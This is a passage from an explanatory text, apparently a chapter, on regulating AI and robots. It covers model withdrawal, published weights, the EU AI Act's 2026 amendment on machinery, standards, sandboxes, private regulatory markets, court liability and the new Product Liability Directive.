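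Immediate withdrawal still disrupts customers' work, because they build it around the behaviour of a particular version. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying customers within days after users complained. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 after about two weeks' notice. Some users objected because they liked the model's manner, which is a weak reason to delay a safety rule. A hospital that has tested its software with one version has a better reason, because it would need to test the software again with the replacement.

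The factory with the purchasing agent would also need time to test a replacement. Running 3,000 test purchases at two minutes each would take 100 hours, or five hours with 20 copies running at once. Even if staff then took two weeks to check the results and change the instructions, the factory could switch in weeks, while replacing a fleet of robots would take years. A regulator could require a month's notice for ordinary rule changes and allow immediate withdrawal when a model is causing serious harm.

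A robot that relies on a hosted model needs more care. If a humanoid loses access to the model while carrying a load, it must still be able to put the load down and reach a stable position. Before ordering a withdrawal, the regulator should know which robots depend on the model and whether they have a tested fallback.

### Why published weights can't be recalled

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run it. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA models, and about a week later someone posted them online. Meta could ask websites to remove the files, but it couldn't delete the copies people had already downloaded.

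A regulator can still reduce the use of such a model by ordering hosting sites to take down the files, stopping cloud companies from offering the model as a service and requiring businesses to remove it from their products. These measures would work fairly well against a model with a common fault, since most businesses would switch to a corrected version. They would do little to stop a criminal, who may need only one private copy.

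The rules on sexual deepfakes in the 2026 amendment to the AI Act reflect this difference. Developers that keep control of a system, for example by offering it through a website, may have to follow up reports of misuse. If someone gets around the safeguards, the developer must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, including whether it was open source. This avoids requiring the impossible, but developers that are least able to fix a model after release may have the lightest duty to do so.

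So none of the five choices can fully correct a mistake once a model's weights are published. The regulator has to require more of the testing before release, including tests of what people could do with the model after removing its safeguards. Developers of open models would reasonably object that this makes publication slower and more expensive, and that outside researchers often find faults the developer missed. A staged release would partly address this objection. The developer could first offer the model through its own servers and give researchers controlled access, then publish the weights if no serious danger appeared. This would delay the benefits of open access by some months, but the developer could still withdraw the model during that time.

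## How can rules keep up with technology that changes faster than law?

Published weights are an extreme case of an old problem. Before release, a regulator can still stop a model but may not know that it is dangerous. By the time the danger is clear, thousands of people may have copies. The British academic David Collingridge described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology early on, when they can't foresee the harm it will do, but by the time they see the harm, factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would help and advised choosing designs that people can still correct after finding a mistake. That advice favours a hosted model over a downloadable one.

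The American law professor Gary Marchant describes a related difficulty, the pacing problem, in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011). Technology changes faster and faster, while legislatures, agencies and courts work as slowly as before or more slowly. Many laws also assume that the technology they regulate will stay much the same. Faster procedures would ease Marchant's problem but wouldn't solve Collingridge's, because a legislature that acts before anyone understands the risk may only turn a wrong guess into law sooner.

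Before assessors can apply a new rule, someone usually has to learn what the risk is, lawmakers have to agree on the rule, and the assessors need standards, laboratories and trained staff. Suppose that for humanoids that kneel to stop, these steps take two, three and two years, or seven years if done one after another. If engineers build the test laboratories while lawmakers negotiate, the total falls to five years. A developer that replaces its AI model every 18 months would still release three new models in that time.

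### Why Europe postponed its own rules

The European Union's AI Act ran into all three delays. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, the EU published it in July 2024 and amended it in 2026, and it will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The original proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of their use. During the negotiations, lawmakers added a chapter on general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT series.

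The last delay, in building the capacity to apply the rules, led to the 2026 amendment. The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as recruitment, and a year later for AI in regulated products. The amendment delayed the first group by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the second by 12 months, to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council explained that the technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment arrangements they needed. In October 2025, CECIMO's *Simplification Priorities for the Digital Omnibus* (2025) had warned that the standards were unlikely to be ready before the end of 2026.

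A missing standard matters because the Act's duties are broad. For example, the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a number. Each company would have had to decide what "appropriate" meant, and two assessors could have disagreed.

The Commission first proposed that the duties start a set time after it confirmed that standards or other guidance were ready, and no later than the two new dates. Lawmakers preferred fixed dates. A flexible start would have protected companies from having to comply without guidance, but also rewarded industry experts on the standards committees for working slowly. Fixed dates avoid that incentive, although they could come before the standards are ready.

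The amendment took only eight months. Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline it postponed. Companies that had prepared on time had therefore spent money earlier than necessary. Because those that counted on a delay were right, more companies may do the same next time.

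The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and says the amendment mainly gave the EU more time. A supporter of the Act's requirements could still agree with the second point. The extra months will help only if the standards and authorities are ready when they end.

### Why machinery left the AI Act's direct rules

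The AI Act divides EU product laws into two groups, Section A and Section B. Its high-risk duties apply directly to products in Section A, such as toys and lifts, alongside each product's own safety law. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, the EU instead writes matching requirements into each product law. The amendment moved machinery, which includes most robots, from Section A to Section B.

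Lawmakers wanted to avoid overlap between the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. A vision system that detects people near a machine could have fallen under both. EUROGIP explains that its maker might then have had to assess the component under one law and the complete machine under the other.

The Commission must now add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, training data, documentation, logs, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. They must also cover quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, a maker that follows the AI Act's standards will get the legal presumption that its AI complies.

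#### Industry's case

Hartmut Rauen of the German machinery association VDMA called the old arrangement "burdensome double regulation" (plasticportal.eu's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy in the implementation*). According to DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), the change saves a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer up to €600,000 in duplicated costs in its first year. DIGITALEUROPE, a technology industry association, had organised a letter supporting the change, and more than 50 other associations signed it.

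That figure is a maximum from an organisation that campaigned for the change. The lasting saving will probably be smaller, because the Commission has to add similar requirements to the Machinery Regulation. A manufacturer will avoid a second procedure but will still have to test its AI and document its training data. VDMA itself warned during the negotiations that a halfway solution might create more confusion than the original rules.

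#### The trade unions' case

industriAll Europe's *Urgent concerns regarding the Digital AI Omnibus* (2026) argues that the change was unnecessary, because the AI Act already let makers include its requirements in their existing machinery assessments. On the day of the final talks, the union federation asked for evidence that the old rules were too burdensome, an assessment of the effect on workers' safety and a binding guarantee that protection would not fall. The final law partly provides the guarantee, since it requires the Commission to keep protection "consistent" with the AI Act. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a page from a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standards work, notes that negotiators received the machinery proposal at short notice.

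In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) of the European Trade Union Confederation describe a failure that the unions fear. A forklift's AI braking system fails to recognise a worker who steps out from behind boxes, and the driver has to brake by hand. Afterwards, no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault. Ståhl and Romani say that the amendment leaves such workers in an uncertain position until 2028.

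Nobody knows exactly what the new requirements will contain. But the postponed duties would have started on the same day, 2 August 2028, even if machinery had stayed in Section A, so moving it to Section B did not cause the wait. Workers will have some protection before then, because the Machinery Regulation applies from January 2027. It includes general safety requirements, record-keeping rules for some safety software and outside assessment of self-evolving safety systems.

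The greater danger is that the Commission finishes late. The duties would have started automatically under Section A, but under Section B machinery makers will have no equivalent AI duties until the Commission has written them. The unions therefore have good reason to demand a timetable with intermediate deadlines.

They also object to a narrower definition of "safety component". ETUC's *AI Omnibus deal weakens worker safety protections* warns that the high-risk rules could fail to cover some AI systems that affect workers. The final text excludes AI used only for purposes such as convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger someone. The forklift's emergency brake still counts as a safety component, because its purpose is to prevent injuries. But AI in a product is high-risk only if the product also needs outside assessment. industriAll Europe says that negotiators had already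 cut the number of machinery categories that always need this assessment from 25 to six. A forklift whose brake stopped learning before sale could fall outside those six categories.

### Broad duties and detailed standards

Since 1985, EU product law has usually set broad duties and left the details to technical standards, which engineers can update without waiting for a new law. This has worked fairly well for factory robots. The legal duty to make machines safe stayed much the same while engineers developed force limits for robots that share a workspace with people.

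Rules typically fall behind because a standard is missing or late, as happened with the AI Act. In October 2026 the Commission proposed reforms to cut the average time for writing a European standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). A developer could still replace its AI model twice in four years. The reforms would also set clearer deadlines and clarify when the Commission can use "common specifications", official technical rules for cases where a standard isn't ready.

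Another danger is capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over its own rules. Companies can pay experts to attend years of meetings, which most unions and consumer groups can't afford. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory reported in 2025 that more than half the members of the European committee on AI standards came from companies or consultancies. These members may also understand the technology best, so excluding them could make the standards worse. Publishing who takes part and what they propose would be a better safeguard. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

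### Letting officials write the details

Under delegated rulemaking, a legislature sets the aim and lets an agency write or update the detailed rules. The Commission will use this method for AI in machinery. Parliament and the member states' governments, meeting in the Council, will have two months to reject its text, or four if either asks for more time, but they can't amend it. To allow four months for this review before the August 2028 deadline, the Commission would have to finish by about the start of April, and makers would then have only four months to study the final version.

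VDMA preferred this procedure to an implementing act, another kind of Commission decision, because the Council would have had little power to block an implementing act. The power to object makes officials more accountable, but it slows rulemaking and gives lobbyists another chance to stop a rule.

US agencies can be slow to write rules. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office found that safety and health standards issued since 1981 by OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, had taken more than seven years on average, and one had taken 19. Lawyers call this problem ossification. Agencies have to complete so many analyses, consultations and reviews that they avoid updating their rules. But OSHA may be an unusually bad case. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied federal rules from 1950 to 1990 and found that ossification was less serious and less widespread than critics believed.

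Delegation probably works best for narrow changes, such as adjusting a number. The Commission can use it to change the AI Act's computing threshold for systemic risk. The Commission's task is much larger for machinery, where it must adapt a set of requirements to products ranging from harvesters to humanoid robots.

### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets a company develop and test a new product for a limited time under a plan it has agreed with the regulator. The regulator learns about the technology before it reaches the general market, which shortens the first delay. Companies get advice and, under the AI Act, protection from certain fines if they follow the plan in good faith. They still have to pay for any harm they cause.

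The best evidence on regulatory sandboxes comes from finance. Britain's financial regulator opened one in 2016 and accepted 50 of the 146 applications for its first two rounds. Of those 50, 41 ran tests. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli et al., 2020) found that companies raised about 15% more capital after entering than similar companies that had not entered. This is good evidence that a sandbox helps companies attract investors. It is much weaker evidence on whether customers were safer, and investors may have treated admission as the regulator's endorsement.

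A sandbox is also usually too small to reveal rare accidents. Suppose 20 robots each work 500 hours a month for six months without a dangerous failure. By the 3/n rule, those 60,000 hours support only a claim that dangerous failures occur less than once per 20,000 hours, while many robot safety functions must fail less than once per million hours. A sandbox is more useful for finding common faults and trying out a test method before a regulator makes it compulsory.

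Europe's AI sandboxes are late, and the amendment gave member states another year, until 2 August 2027, to open at least one each. Robot makers may have to wait longer, because AI in machinery can use these sandboxes only once the Machinery Regulation contains the matching AI requirements. Member states may allow real-world tests outside the sandboxes, but each must first set rules for these tests.

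### Expiry and review dates

An expiry clause ends a law on a set date unless lawmakers renew it, so they have to look at the evidence again. A review clause only requires someone to report on how the law is working. Expiry could suit an early rule for humanoid robots, such as a requirement to keep people out of the area where a robot could fall. Lawmakers could adopt the rule before they had good data, then let it lapse if the robots proved safe without it.

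But a good rule can expire because of a political dispute that has little to do with safety. American security rules for about 3,200 high-risk chemical facilities lapsed in July 2023, and inspectors lost their legal authority. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend the rules, but one senator blocked a quick vote in the Senate.

Automatic renewal prevents such accidents but weakens the pressure to review. The Commission's power to write AI rules for machinery lasts five years and renews automatically for another five unless Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission must report on its use of the power nine months before each period ends, but the power continues even if lawmakers ignore the report.

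Lawmakers could decide whether a rule expires by default by considering which would be worse, ending it too early or keeping it too long. If removing a safeguard too early could kill people, the rule should stay in force until someone votes to end it. Expiry suits exemptions and temporary permissions better, because a company that wants an extension has a strong reason to supply the evidence.

### Management-based rules

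A regulator can impose management-based rules before anyone knows which design is safest, and a company can change its risk plan whenever the technology changes.

Lori Bennear (2007) tested this approach in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* In the 1990s, 14 American states required factories to plan how they would reduce toxic pollution. Factories in these states cut their releases more than factories elsewhere, although the effect seems to have faded after about six years. The result is encouraging because many of these laws, like the Massachusetts one described earlier, didn't force factories to carry out their plans. Writing a plan probably helped managers notice changes that saved money. Planning would have less effect on an AI developer if the safest choice were to pause an expensive training run.

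The usual failure is box-ticking. Before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, BP had an approved plan for oil spills in the Gulf of Mexico that listed walruses among the local wildlife, although none live there, and named an expert who had died years earlier. BP had met the requirement to have a plan, but apparently nobody had read it carefully. Inspectors would learn more from surprise tests, like those suggested earlier for AI developers, than from another document.

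### Competing private regulators

Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed a more radical change in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*. The government would set the results it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to choose and pay one of these regulators. The regulators would compete to invent better and cheaper methods of supervision, and any that failed to achieve the required results would lose their licence. Private regulators could pay higher salaries than the government and change their methods without a new law, so the proposal addresses both the shortage of expertise and slow rulemaking.

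No country has tried the full system for advanced AI. The closest good evidence concerns auditors, who face the same temptation to please the companies that pay them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

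The experiment supports using private inspectors, but it raises a problem for a market in which companies choose their own. The auditors became more honest when plants could no longer choose them, while Clark and Hadfield rely on companies' choice to create competition. Their solution is to have the government judge private regulators by results. That could work for warehouse injuries, which are fairly common. But a private regulator of AI models could supervise badly for years before a rare catastrophe exposed it, and meanwhile developers would have reason to choose the most lenient regulator. A safer version would let private regulators compete for government contracts and have the government assign them to companies.

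### Could courts adapt better than new laws?

Some lawyers think legislatures should mostly stop trying to keep up with technology. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that general law already covers most of the harm new technology can do. A person can sue over an injury, a broken contract or a fraud whether the cause is a printing press or a chatbot. Judges decide one dispute at a time, so the law can adapt gradually to problems that have occurred. Dickinson argues that legal change in response to technology should be "rare, modest, and general".

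Dickinson's first argument against special laws is that lawmakers have to guess how a technology will develop, and may make rules before they understand the problem. Large companies also have the money and motivation to shape those rules, which can burden smaller competitors. Agencies find it hard to update existing rules, so an early mistake can lock in an outdated design and discourage experiments with better ones.

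The AI Act's history supports parts of this argument. Lawmakers had to add general-purpose models partway through, industry lobbying changed the rules for machinery, and the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems before any of them had taken effect. But much of that delay occurred because the necessary standards and authorities were not in place. A court deciding whether a learned controller was reasonably safe would also lack an accepted test.

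Courts can also be slow. In April 2019 a Tesla using the company's Autopilot driver-assistance software hit a parked car in Florida and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it. A jury found Tesla partly responsible in August 2025 and ordered it to pay about $243 million. An award that large gives carmakers a reason to be careful, but it came more than six years after the crash. Tesla had updated the software many times by then, so the jury was judging a version that the company had largely replaced.

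Proving the cause can be harder still. Suppose a fleet of robots injured 60 people a year until a software update raised the number to 100. The update caused 40 of the 100 injuries, but nobody can tell which. Each victim can show only a 40% chance that the update caused their injury. Courts normally require claimants to show that the alleged cause was more likely than not responsible, so all 100 could lose and the maker would pay nothing.

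Judges have sometimes found a way round this. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women were harmed because their mothers had taken a drug called DES during pregnancy, but they couldn't identify which company had made the pills. California's highest court let them claim from the manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. Dickinson admires this kind of adaptation. But the ruling came decades after the mothers took the drug, and many courts elsewhere refused to follow it.

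Liability also fails when a company can't pay for all the harm it causes. The Californian power company PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, facing an estimated $30 billion in liabilities from wildfires. It later agreed to a $13.5 billion settlement with victims, about half of it in shares, and the fund that paid them couldn't meet every claim in full. An AI disaster could do much more damage than those wildfires.

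General liability law therefore works well for ordinary accidents from new products, especially before anyone knows what a detailed rule should contain. But it depends on legislation more than Dickinson's argument suggests, because victims need evidence. A law that requires robots to record their decisions helps injured workers as well as inspectors. For rare disasters that no company could pay for, lawmakers have to act before the harm occurs.

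### What changes for software on 9 December 2026

The EU has updated its liability law instead of leaving judges to adapt it. Its new Product Liability Directive replaces rules from 1985. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that companies place on the market from that date. It keeps strict liability, so a victim must show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless.

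| | 1985 rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Unclear whether it counts as a product | Counts as a product, whether installed on a device or used online |
| Updates | Court looks mainly at the product as first sold | Maker also answers for faulty updates and missing safety updates while it controls the product |
| Evidence | Victim may struggle to get the maker's records | Court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence |
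| Damage covered | Injury, and private property above a €500 threshold | Also covers medically recognised psychological harm and lost private data, with no threshold |
| Final deadline for claims | 10 years | 10 years, or 25 if an injury is slow to appear |

Suppose the warehouse robot from the earlier example injures a worker after the update that made it faster. The worker presents a plausible claim, and the court orders the maker to hand over its test records. The records show that the new controller had little testing and that the guard could no longer stop the robot in time. If the maker instead refuses to hand them over, the court presumes that the robot was defective. If the software is so complex that proving a defect or its link to the injury would be excessively difficult, the worker may need to show only that the defect or link was likely. The maker can still try to prove otherwise.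 A company that supplied a defective AI model for the robot may also be liable.

These rules help victims who cannot prove what caused their harm, but they leave several gaps. The directive lets only individuals claim compensation, so the factory whose purchasing agent pays a fraudster cannot use it. The directive also excludes free, open-source software developed or supplied outside a business, although a company that builds such software into a robot is responsible for the robot. In most cases, a maker can still avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while it controlled the product. If no known test could have revealed a fault in a learned controller, the victim might bear the loss.

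Robots sold before the deadline stay under the old rules, and the delay in machinery law could affect claims over newer ones too. A court presumes that a product is defective if it fails to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm that occurred. Until the Commission adds its AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, a worker injured by an AI-controlled forklift will have fewer such requirements to rely on.
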